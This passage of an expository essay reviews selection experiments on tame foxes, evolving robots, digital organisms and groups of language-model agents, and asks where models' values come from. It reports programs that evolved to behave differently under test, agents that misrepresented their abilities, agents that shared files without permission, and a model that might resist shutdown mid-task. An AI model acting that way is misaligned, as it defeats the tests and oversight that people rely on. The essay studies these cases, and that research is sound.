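Experimenters can choose which foxes, robots or programs reproduce, then watch social behaviour change over the generations. Anthropologists and primatologists have no such control over their subjects' ancestry. In most of these experiments nobody teaches the subjects anything, so any lasting change in how they treat one another comes from selection or chance.

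### Breeding tame foxes

The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known of these experiments in 1959 in Novosibirsk, Siberia. He thought people had domesticated every species by favouring the tamest animals, and that other common features of domestic animals, such as floppy ears and white patches, were by-products. He started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes and bred from the tamest. Most of the original foxes came from a fur farm in Estonia.

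His colleague Lyudmila Trut (1999) describes the procedure in *Early Canid Domestication*. An experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, once a month from the time the pup was one month old until it was six or seven months old. The researchers then scored the young foxes only for tameness. They typically let only 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females breed. They did not train the foxes, and most lived in cages with little human contact.

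In the sixth generation, some pups began to whimper for attention and lick the experimenters as dogs do. Trut's group called them the "domesticated elite". According to Trut's later account, *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, they made up 2 per cent of that generation, 18 per cent by the tenth, 35 per cent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by 1999.

A standard formula from animal breeding helps to explain the speed:

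R = h²S

Here S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on, and R is how far their offspring exceed the old average. Trut reports that about 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' defensive reaction to people was genetic. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5 per cent of males and 20 per cent of females average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so R is about 0.35 × 1.7, or 0.6 standard deviations. After four generations at that rate, the average fox would be tamer than 99 per cent of the founders, without any new mutations. The real gain was probably smaller, because selection uses up variation and parents do not pass on every genetic effect reliably.

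### Pups with another line's mother

Tame mothers might have taught their pups to be tame. To test this, Trut and her colleagues used a second line of foxes bred for aggression towards people. About a week into pregnancy, they moved embryos from tame females into aggressive ones and from aggressive females into tame ones. Each surrogate kept some of her own embryos, and the researchers later told the pups apart by coat colour.

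This is like moving an infant between villages, except that the move takes place before birth. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. In one litter, the tame pups of an aggressive surrogate ran to the cage door wagging their tails when a person came near. The surrogate growled at them, seized them by the neck and threw them back into the nest. Trut reports seeing the same pattern repeatedly. The observers may have been biased, because they could have inferred what behaviour to expect from the coat colours that identified the pups, though tail-wagging and aggression are hard to confuse.

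The transplants show that genes explain the difference between the two lines, but Trut estimated that most of the variation among foxes in the farm population had other causes.

Selection also seems to have changed what the foxes could learn. Ordinary fox pups first show fear of unfamiliar things at about six weeks, and the selected pups at nine weeks or later. Trut points out that this gives the selected pups more time to form bonds with people. Their friendliness may therefore depend partly on inheriting a longer period for becoming attached to whoever is around, which resembles the inherited readiness to learn norms that some theorists propose for humans. A selected pup that never met a person in those weeks might not become as friendly.

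The tame foxes were also less friendly to each other than to people. When several shared an enclosure, they competed for the handler's attention and snarled fiercely at one another. The breeders had selected for how foxes treat people, and that was the behaviour that improved. Anyone hoping to domesticate artificial agents in the same way would need to test how the agents treat everyone they might affect, not only the people selecting them.

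### The foxes' Canadian ancestors

Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, writes that the experiment started from "what amounted to a population of wild foxes". Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, show that this is misleading. Fur farmers on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, had been breeding silver foxes since the 1880s, and in 1928 a promoter of the trade supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia. The maternally inherited DNA of 24 foxes from the experiment all traced back to Canada. Photographs from the 1920s show Canadian farm foxes feeding beside people and lying in a man's arms.

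The Canadian farmers chose foxes for their fur, and Lord and colleagues found no record of deliberate breeding for friendliness. But experts at the time noticed that docile foxes had more young, and most wild foxes would not breed in captivity. The farmers probably selected for calm animals for decades without meaning to.

Trut had said in 1999 that the founders were already tamer than wild foxes. Their tameness affects how far one can generalise from the speed of the change, because Belyaev made a rare existing tendency common and did not have to wait for a new one to appear. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few bred in captivity, and he gave up. A species with no friendly individuals to begin with might take far longer to tame, or might never become tame.

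The physical by-products are more doubtful than the tameness. White patches appeared in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of unselected ones, and curled tails in 9 per cent and 1 per cent. But the Canadian farmers had bred for white markings, and in small populations such differences can arise by chance. Nobody has shown that the tamer foxes within the selected line are also the ones with patches. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* adds that the line bred for aggression has some of the same traits, which is hard to explain if tameness causes them. Zeder (2020), in *Straw Foxes*, replied that the evaluation by Lord and colleagues "comes up short". The dispute does not extend to the main result, because Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes have heritable differences in social development.

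### Hamilton's rule

Foxes breed once a year, and researchers cannot easily measure how much a fox loses by acting friendly. Experiments with simulated robots avoid both problems and allow an exact test of the best-known theory of how selection can produce altruism.

In biology, an altruistic act is one that lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises someone else's. Kin selection favours such acts under the condition already described, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton set out in 1964. With c for the cost to the actor, b for the benefit to others and r for their genetic relatedness to the actor, it is

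rb > c

Suppose a robot finds food and can either keep it and gain 1 point, or give it up so that others gain 2 points between them. If relatedness (r) is 0.75, the genes that made it share lose 1 point in the robot itself and gain 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points through copies of themselves in the others, so sharing should spread. If r is 0.25, they gain only 0.5 points and sharing should die out. The threshold is r = c/b, the sharer's loss divided by the others' total gain, which here is 0.5.

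Relatedness (r) in this sense measures how much more alike two individuals are than two random members of the population. Even if all members are nearly identical, r is zero when groups form at random. So the worry that AI systems would favour one another because they share code applies only where they compete with systems that share less of it.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A simple neural network controlled each robot, and 33 genes set the strengths of the network's connections. One of the network's outputs determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item or gave it to the other seven. Each population had 200 groups, and the robots with the most points were the most likely to pass on their genes. The genes were random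 at first, and the robots moved about aimlessly.

Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by cloning. In a group with six copies of one robot and two unrelated robots, for example, two members picked at random are copies of each other with probability 6/8 × 5/7, or about 0.54. They combined five levels of relatedness with five cost-to-benefit ratios, and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations for 500 generations.

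Altruism evolved whenever r was greater than c/b and nearly disappeared whenever r was smaller. When r equalled c/b, selection favoured neither more sharing nor less. The average level of sharing stayed near its starting value of one half, while individual populations drifted in both directions.

Unrelated robots evolved to share almost nothing, even when an item was worth far more to the group if shared. In one treatment, an item gave the robot that found it 1 point if kept, or gave the other seven robots in its group 100 points in total if shared. If each of the eight robots found one item, each would have ended up with 100 points if they all shared and 1 point if none did. But a robot that kept its item always did slightly better than one that shared it, whatever the rest of the group did, and the benefit of sharing was split equally among its competitors.

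Hamilton derived his rule by assuming that genes have small effects. The rule still predicted the outcome in these robots, even though a single moderate mutation changed foraging performance by more than a quarter in over 40 per cent of those tested. But the experimenters had made every shared item worth the same regardless of what the other robots did. In nature, help is often worth more when others are helping too, as when several animals have to act together to drive off a predator. Biologists can also seldom measure b and c well enough to check the rule so precisely.

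Relatedness also mattered in other simulations. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots with no memory evolved to help when their partners were clones. With unrelated partners, they helped less often than they would have by chance, so they were actively avoiding helping.

Whether unrelated robots behave selfishly also depends on what earns a reward. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment with large objects that a robot could not move alone and small ones that it could. When the arena contained only large objects, the robots evolved to cooperate in pushing them. When it contained both, unrelated robots chose the small ones because that best raised their own scores, while related robots kept cooperating at their own expense.

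### Honest and deceptive signals

Telling the truth can also be altruistic, if it helps others but disadvantages the speaker. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from very close. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. A robot that lit up beside the food would help its colony find the food but risked being pushed out, because only eight robots could feed at once.

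The experimenters varied whether the robots in a colony were identical or unrelated, and whether the next generation came from the best individual robots or the best colonies. For each of the four combinations, they evolved 20 separate populations of 100 colonies for 500 generations.

| | Best individuals reproduce | Best colonies reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Identical robots | Useful signals | Useful signals |
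| Unrelated robots | Misleading signals | Useful signals |

Only unrelated robots that competed as individuals evolved to mislead. They tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of the 20 populations the others were still attracted to the light. These colonies did worse than colonies whose lights the experimenters had disabled. Floreano and colleagues suggest that blue light was at first a reliable sign of food, because robots gathered there and some of them happened to be lit. Once robots had evolved to approach the light, a robot could gain by lighting up away from the food.

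Unrelated robots signalled usefully when whole colonies succeeded or failed together, so close kinship is not necessary for honesty. But in the trials without blue lights, unrelated robots selected by colony foraged worst of all, probably because poor foragers reproduced whenever they had good companions.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at unrelated robots that compete as individuals. At first the robots flashed at random, and the light from those crowded around the food revealed its location. The light was most informative in the 16th generation. The robots then evolved to emit less light near the food, and from about the 50th generation they emitted less there than anywhere else.

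Lighting up beside the food never disappeared completely. At the end of the experiment, about 61 per cent of the robots never did it, but 11 per cent did it more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues have a simpler explanation for this than honesty. As the light became less informative, the other robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up lost little by doing so. Selection against the habit therefore weakened before eliminating it, and new mutations kept bringing it back.

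Living things show a similar pattern. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* reports a selection experiment on microbes that coordinate by releasing chemical signals. Their signalling partly broke down when the interacting microbes were less closely related.

### Opposite conventions without learning

Colonies of identical robots, selected as colonies, evolved different signals. Floreano and colleagues found that in 12 of the 20 populations, robots lit up near the food and their companions approached the blue light. In the other eight, robots lit up near the poison, and in seven of those their companions fled from the light. Average scores were about a quarter lower under the second system, but no population switched systems in the last 200 generations. In a colony that avoided blue light, a robot that began to light up near the food would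 have driven its companions away from the food.

Two of these robot populations differ much as neighbouring vervet groups do when they eat different colours of maize. The same light attracts robots in one population and repels them in the other. But no robot learned its signal from another, because its genes fixed its network for life. A robot moved to the other population would go on using its old signal, whereas nearly all the migrating vervets changed their habits, so arbitrary differences between populations are poor evidence of teaching unless somebody has also observed what newcomers do.

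The experiment also suggests that an inferior convention can change when a population has less to lose from a period of confusion. Where selection favoured cooperation less, robots that signalled near poison did so only about a fifth of the time, and four of those populations later switched to signalling near food.

### Programs that behaved differently under test

In the fox and robot experiments, people or their software selected which individuals reproduced. Digital organisms are computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for processor time. The experimenter sets the conditions, but the programs reproduce on their own.

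*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which such experiments had results nobody intended. In one, a researcher wanted to stop a population from evolving faster replication. The system ran each new variant through a separate test and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The replication rate held steady for a while and then began to rise again, because the population had filled with programs that replicated quickly only outside the test.

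Variation produced some programs that happened to behave differently in the two settings, and the test removed their rivals. None of the programs knew they were being tested or intended to deceive. Behaviour that defeats a test can therefore evolve in a population with no motives at all, if it brings some advantage once the test is over. This bears on the objection that an AI system would hide its motives from its developers only if it were already selfish.

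That condition explains why the foxes did not do the same. The researchers arranged every mating, so a fox that was gentle during its monthly test and savage the rest of the time would have had no more pups than one that was always gentle. In the digital population, the test was only a filter, and whatever passed could multiply at its real speed. A selector who controls all reproduction therefore faces much less risk of this than one who tests individuals and then lets them reproduce freely.

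The collection contains cases chosen from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so it shows that such things happen but not how often. Many unintended results are much duller. For example, Waibel and colleagues avoided making sharing completely free, because nothing would then have rewarded finding food in groups of unrelated robots, and many populations died out without collecting any.

### From inherited behaviour to norms

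Hamilton's rule does not depend on DNA, and it held for robots whose genes were strings of numbers. That makes it one of the better guides to alien life. If a species' young grow up among close relatives, we can expect the species to have evolved some tendency to help relatives, whatever its chemistry. But the experimenters chose the values of r, b and c, and nobody knows them for an alien species. They could be very different in one that reproduces by cloning or scatters its eggs in the sea.

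Five hundred generations is also too short a time for an advantage of one part in a thousand to have much visible effect, though such an advantage could transform an old civilisation. Experiments of this length reveal the effects of strong selection but little about the weak, persistent selection that might matter over a million years.

The greater difficulty is that none of these subjects had norms. A robot shares food when a number in its network exceeds a threshold. It cannot think that others ought to share, and it does nothing to those that don't. The aggressive vixen who threw her foster pups back into the nest came closest to enforcing a rule. She failed, though the pups were only a few weeks old and no other fox joined in.

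Floreano and colleagues note that elaborate communication mostly evolves among relatives, with humans as a notable exception. They suggest that people may be honest with strangers because favours are returned and reputations spread. Their robots could not recognise one another, remember who had misled them or warn others.

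## Experiments on norms among groups of language models

Unlike those robots, language models can remember who misled them and warn others, if the text they receive includes a record of earlier events. In experiments on groups of language models, researchers do not change the models' weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Agents change their behaviour only because they read something different, so anything that spreads between them spreads as text. All the agents in a group usually run on the same model. If two groups running on the same model end up with different norms, ancestry cannot explain the difference.

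### Agreeing on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language model agents would form a shared convention. They used Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a typical run, they repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random and had each choose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw a record of its last five rounds. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a larger group.

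With all four models, the groups came to agree on a single letter, and all but the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, as did groups that could choose any of the 26 letters.

No agent earned anything for agreeing with the whole group. Much simpler simulated learners, which only keep a list of names and shorten it after each match, converge in nearly the same way. Such agreement therefore requires memory and repeated contact, but no understanding of society. It is also only a convention, which nobody has to enforce because once everyone uses the same letter, an agent that departs from it immediately loses points.

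### A bias that appears only in groups

If the letters were interchangeable, groups should settle on each about equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this with only two letters, Q and M. Agents with no history chose each letter about equally often, whichever model they used. But groups of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agents settled on M in all 40 runs, and groups of Llama 2 agents did so in 36 of 40. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on M in 26 of 40 runs. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time, so the evidence of bias in that model is weak.

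In Llama 3.1, the bias came from how agents responded to their past rounds. After one match they nearly always kept their letter, and after one mismatch they nearly always switched to their partner's. By the third round, they treated the two letters differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Across all likely histories, M's share rose to 56 per cent. Agents that favoured M then made M more likely to succeed for their partners.

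Under the conformity model, a population that starts evenly divided could settle on either convention. Interaction led these groups to settle on a convention, and it was nearly always the same one, largely because training had left the models slightly biased toward it. Ruse and Wilson described something similar in people, whose inherited colour vision makes some colour vocabularies easier to learn than others. But the size of the bias depends on the labels. When the choice was between F and J, groups of Llama 3 agents settled on F in 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance.

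Post-training cannot be the only cause of the leaning. Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 that had only undergone pretraining. It started with almost no preference between the two options, which were random strings of letters and digits, but favoured one by the second round.

### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one letter and made some of the agents always use the other. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that would convert the rest:

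| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

In a comparable experiment with people, about 25 per cent of the group had to be committed to a new convention to change the group's. This threshold differs among the four language models, and for three of them it also depends on which letter the group starts with. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q even when no agent was committed to M. Someone who controlled only a few agents could therefore change a group's convention if the model already favoured the new one.

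These figures may make conventions look more fragile than they would be among people. The agents remembered at most five rounds, so a convention that had lasted a thousand rounds was no harder to overturn than one that had lasted five. The Llama 3 figures also come from three runs per condition, compared with ten for the other models.

### Whether the models already knew the game

The naming game is well known in social science, so the models' training text probably included descriptions of it. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the agents may have been reproducing results from that text. Barrie and Törnberg showed a model the prompt and asked whether it resembled any known theory, what a player should do after a success, and how the game would end. The model replied that the prompt described a coordination game,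 that a player should repeat a successful choice, and that the players would quickly converge.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, put similar questions to several models and asked whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. In every answer, the model assumed it had a single partner. If agents had followed the model's advice and kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed. A model replaying a memorised result should also not abandon an established convention because a few agents refuse to follow it.

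This reply is convincing about the outcome, since the agents could not have learned to prefer M to Q from an article about the naming game. It is less convincing about the rule that individual agents followed. After one success, Llama 3.1 agents repeated their choice 99 per cent of the time, which is what a model recommends when asked, and they may well have learned to do so from human writing. The agents probably already had a way of coordinating before the game and formed the particular convention while playing it.

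Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that recall is a bigger problem in other games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. When they tried this game informally in early 2024, most models' outputs cited published research as the basis for their choices. This matters for the study of ethics because the games that test fairness and generosity are the ones with famous results.

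### Generosity over ten generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, an early experiment on several generations of agents, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested the generosity of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Each of 12 agents began with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could give some of what they had to a partner, who received double the amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect the same partner to repay it. But donors could see how much the partner had last given, and how generous the partner's recent contacts had been.

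The six richest agents survived to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies as advice and wrote their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole experiment five times for each model.

Only the Claude agents grew richer on average over the generations, which means they were giving more. The GPT-4o agents gave less over time in all five runs. Some Gemini groups improved for a while and then collapsed. Cooperation also failed to develop in two of the five Claude runs. The first generation in those two runs gave an average of 44 and 47 per cent of what it had, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the other three. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there may be a threshold of initial generosity below which a group is bound to fail, but five runs are too few to establish one.

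The strategies also became more elaborate. In the first generation, one Claude agent planned to start by giving 40 per cent and then roughly match what others had given. By the tenth, another planned to start at 62 per cent and cut its gifts to anyone who had recently given less than 24 per cent. One GPT-4o agent opened with a gift of 20 per cent in the first generation, and another opened with 6 per cent in the tenth.

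Vallinder and Hughes point out a possible explanation for this result other than cultural evolution of a norm against free-riding, which is what it looks like. Each model may have tended to revise advice in one direction. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors who advised them, and new GPT-4o agents were often less so. If survival were random, so that successful strategies were not selected, and each newcomer gave 8 per cent more than its advisers, average giving would still rise by 4 per cent a generation, because half the group is new each time. That is about as fast as in the best Claude run. In the Price equation, all of this change would come from the term for changes during inheritance.

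Some evidence suggests that selection also played a part. In the best Claude run, the survivors were increasingly generous in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. Vallinder and Hughes propose separating the two effects by comparing the strategies of new agents while keeping the rest of the group fixed.

*CoopEval* (2026) tested newer models in related social dilemmas and found that they consistently defected, usually every time, when the game had no mechanism to support cooperation, such as repetition or reputation. Training on human writing about kindness does not seem to make these models cooperate unconditionally. But they may also be repeating game theory textbooks, which recommend defecting in a single round of such games.

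### Punishment among agents

Vallinder and Hughes also ran a version of the donor game in which a donor could punish the recipient by spending some resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. The Gemini agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. The GPT-4o agents punished in under 2 per cent, with little effect on their wealth.

The Claude agents grew richer when punishment was available, although they used it only about once in 1,700 encounters. Perhaps the threat of punishment was enough to produce the gain, or the mention of it led them to write different strategies. Their results varied so much between runs that the improvement might be due to chance. In any case, training on human text did not reliably make agents willing to punish.

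Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tested Boyd and Richerson's punishment model with eight Llama 3 agents that shared restaurant bills. An agent could order a cheap meal, or an expensive one that the others would help to pay for. The experimenters assigned each agent a strategy. "Moralists", for instance, ordered cheaply and punished both people who ordered expensive meals and people who failed to punish them. "Reluctant cooperators" ordered expensive meals until someone punished them. After each meal, an agent could switch to the strategy of a randomly chosen agent, with probability

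1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is how many points ahead the other agent was. An agent 2 points behind would switch about 88 per cent of the time.

Strategies that included punishment took over when a punishment reduced the target's payoff by three or six times as much as the punisher's. Reluctant cooperators took over instead when the experimenters let the model set these losses, apparently because the losses it set were too small to make reluctant cooperation unprofitable.

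The agents followed their assigned strategies perfectly, and a formula decided when they switched, so the fact that punishers took over mainly confirms the arithmetic of the original model. The runs in which Llama 3 set the penalties reveal more about the agents, because the experimenters had not told them how severe to be. But Warnakulasuriya and colleagues ran each condition only once, for ten rounds, and describe their results as preliminary.

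### Sharing a lake

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave agents more freedom to make their own rules. Groups of agents fished in a shared lake, and the fish that remained after each round grew in number by

rR(1 − R/K)

where R is the remaining stock, K is the most the lake can hold and r is the growth rate. In a lake that can hold 100 fish, a remaining stock of 50 gains 5 fish if r is 0.2 and 15 if r is 0.6. A group that catches 10 fish a round would therefore soon empty the first lake but not the second. Catching too little was also dangerous, because agents had to eat.

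In each round, agents decided how hard to fish, could punish others at some loss to themselves, and saw how their peers were doing. They then proposed rules for the group in ordinary language and voted on them. Gupta and colleagues didn't tell the agents how their actions would affect their results, partly to stop models from retrieving a known strategy from their training text. This makes it harder for a model to recall the best number of fish to catch, but it could still recognise the moral of a story about overfishing.

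The experimenters also gave each agent an altruistic starting norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". They ran ten trials per condition and ended each trial when the fish ran out, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

In the fast-growing lake, the choice among seven models accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in how long groups lasted, while the mix of starting norms accounted for 2 per cent. Groups of DeepSeek R1 agents often lasted all 50 rounds, whereas GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups typically lasted about 30, whichever norm they started with. In the slow-growing lake, the model mattered less. Groups of larger models lasted longer when they started with altruistic norms, but groups of smaller models collapsed early whichever norms they started with.

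A sentence of instruction at the start of a game is a much weaker influence than a human upbringing. The result still counts against the idea that agents like these will adopt any norm someone gives them, because the instruction did not replace the habits they had learned in training.

Voting helped more than copying. When agents could neither see how their peers were doing nor vote on a rule, groups lasted an average of 16 rounds. They lasted about 18 with only information about their peers, and 27 with only a vote. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents with selfish starting norms may imitate peers who have done well in the short term, who may be the ones who overfished. Removing punishment from a simulation of simple programmed agents made cooperation collapse faster, but its role among language models is less clear because the comparison of voting and copying left punishment in place.

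### Judging people who refuse to help

Models may also affect norms by judging people. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions in which one person helped or refused to help another. Each description included the second person's reputation, and the model had to say whether the first person was good or bad.

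Nearly all the models considered it good to help a good person and bad to refuse. They disagreed about how to treat a person with a bad reputation. Pires and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a whole population judged by a given norm. The simulated people were simple programs that could help everyone, nobody or only those in good standing, and they copied whichever strategy paid best. The last column gives the average level of cooperation on a scale from 0 to 1:

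| Norm | Helping a bad person is | Refusing a bad person is | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 came close to stern judging. Its norm produced the most cooperation when everyone shared the same opinion of each person, but almost none when people formed their own opinions. If two observers disagree about whether a recipient is bad, stern judging makes them disagree about anyone who refuses to help him, so each disagreement leads to more disagreements. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation, and its norm produced moderate cooperation whether or not opinions were shared.

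When Pires and colleagues gave some of the models the goal of maximising cooperation, those models moved towards image scoring. With shared reputations, this shift would often have produced less cooperation than the models' original norms.

These models did not learn their judgements from one another. Their agreement about how to treat good people probably comes from human writing, which most of them would have been trained on in large amounts, so it should not be counted as 21 independent discoveries of the same norm. Their disagreement is harder to explain by recall alone, because models trained on much of the same material still arrived at different rules.

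### A market with a control group

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that included the control the donor game lacked. Groups of 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the model wrote instructions for its replacement by revising those of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them how they were paid.

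One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another did not penalise mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token an agent wrote. In a third condition, the experimenters replaced two agents at random each round, so instructions changed and spread without selection. They ran each condition ten times:

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
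|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that wrote 160 tokens lasted about 17 rounds. Agents that wrote less also worked through fewer steps, so they made more mistakes. Accuracy collapsed because the reasoning it depended on cost money, even though no rule in this market rewarded wrong answers.

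Accuracy also seemed to rise in the control, which had no selection, perhaps because the model tended to make instructions more thorough whenever it rewrote them. With only ten runs, the rise could be chance. Without the control, an experimenter would have credited selection with all of the improvement in the market with fines. The market that charged for tokens provides the clearest evidence of selection, because accuracy fell sharply there but, if anything, rose in the control.

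Giving short answers is a trait and not a norm, since no agent expected it of the others or objected when they wrote more. But the same process could act on instructions about honesty or fairness if following them cost money. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and others in which agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

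In all these experiments, the researchers decided what agents could pass on to one another. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had shared messages and files without permission, which suggests that agents also pass things on to one another outside experiments designed to study this.

### Controls for recall

Several of these studies included a control that rules out one kind of recall. Flint Ashery and colleagues used random strings, which the models could not have read anything relevant about. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs. Pilgrim and colleagues did not tell agents that they were competing, so the agents could not have applied anything they had read about how to win. These controls cannot show that a norm of generosity or fairness was new, because agents that share in an unfamiliar game may still be applying what they have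 read about sharing.

A stronger test would reward a norm that human writing rarely recommends, such as giving most to whoever has given least. If agents came to follow and enforce it only in groups that rewarded it, they would be unlikely to be recalling it from training. Researchers could also place exact copies of a new agent in a generous group and a selfish one, a comparison that is impossible with human infants. If each copy came to behave like its neighbours and later punished those who did not, the norm would have come from the group. If the copies stayed equally generous in both groups, they would be following what they had already learned in training.

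The most direct control would be to train one model on ordinary writing and another on writing with discussions of sharing, reputation and punishment removed, then have groups of each play the same game. None of these experiments could make that comparison, because they all used models that companies had already trained.

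## Tests of where trained language models get their values

Other researchers test models one at a time to find out where their apparent values come from, and a few have trained their own models so that they could change the training text. There are at least four possible sources. Suppose a model is halfway through a task when it learns that its operators will replace it tonight.

If a language model's values come from human text, it will respond to a test scene as people, or machines in fiction, tend to respond in such scenes. Models that learned from different text should then respond differently, and a dramatic scene should have more effect than a dull one.

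If a model's values come from post-training to meet written standards, its response depends on what the developer asked for. Models from different companies should differ even if they were pretrained on much the same text, and they should behave most reliably in situations like those in their training.

A model that developers rewarded only for completing tasks may have learned to get past whatever interrupts it. If so, it would probably try to get around a shutdown during a task, much as it would a broken program, and probably wouldn't resist one after the task was finished.

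Finally, the model may resist being switched off because it works out that it couldn't then finish the task, which would be instrumental convergence within a single conversation. If so, it should resist only when resistance is likely to work and its replacement would do the job worse. A model that had only learned a habit of continuing its task might resist even when doing so could not help.

### Which people models resemble

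The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since the 1980s. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers use ten of its indicators, including trust in other people, the importance of God, attitudes to abortion and national pride, to place societies on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression. "Survival" here means a concern with economic and physical security, not a wish to go on living.

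Researchers can give a model survey questions that people have already answered and see whose answers it most resembles. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that models' answers to prompts in English, Czech and German were closer to Western survey results than to those from Iran or China. For most models, agreement with a country's results was higher when the prompt was in that country's language. The correlation between matching language and agreement reached 0.37 for EuroLLM, which was trained mainly on European text, so matching language explained at most about 14 per cent of the variation in agreement. Qwen, a multilingual model, gave more uniform results.

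One would expect this pattern if models pick up values from the people who wrote their training text. Post-training could also contribute, since the people who write and rate sample answers have a culture too. The pattern is harder to explain if every capable model reaches the same values by reasoning, because the language of a question should then make little difference.

### Whether the answers are stable

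However, a model may not have settled answers to compare. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that all the models tested changed their answers significantly when only the format of the question changed, for example when a scale ran downwards instead of upwards. These changes were often larger than the differences between human cultures.

A model's position on the cultural map also combines reliable and unreliable measurements. According to *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), models answered some questions reliably, such as the one about respect for authority, but not those about abortion and national pride. Some models refused certain questions, and safety training makes refusal most likely on sensitive subjects. The researchers reworded one question about God because a model refused to answer the original, and the reworded version was the noisiest question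 in the set. It became less noisy when they went back to the survey's own wording.

The way researchers collect answers also affects the results. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 55 per cent and "disagree" 45 per cent. If the software always takes the most likely answer, it will record "agree" every time, as if it had surveyed a unanimous population. "On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions" confirms that this method misestimates both the average agreement with human surveys and the spread of answers.

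These findings are a good reason to distrust any exact position on the map. They are weaker evidence against the idea that models learn values from human text. That text contains every opinion in the survey, so a model that has learned to continue all of them might well switch between them when the format changes. The instability is stronger evidence against the view that a model has one fixed set of values. But a model doesn't have to act on its survey answers, and its choices might be steadier than its opinions.

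### Changing the text about AI

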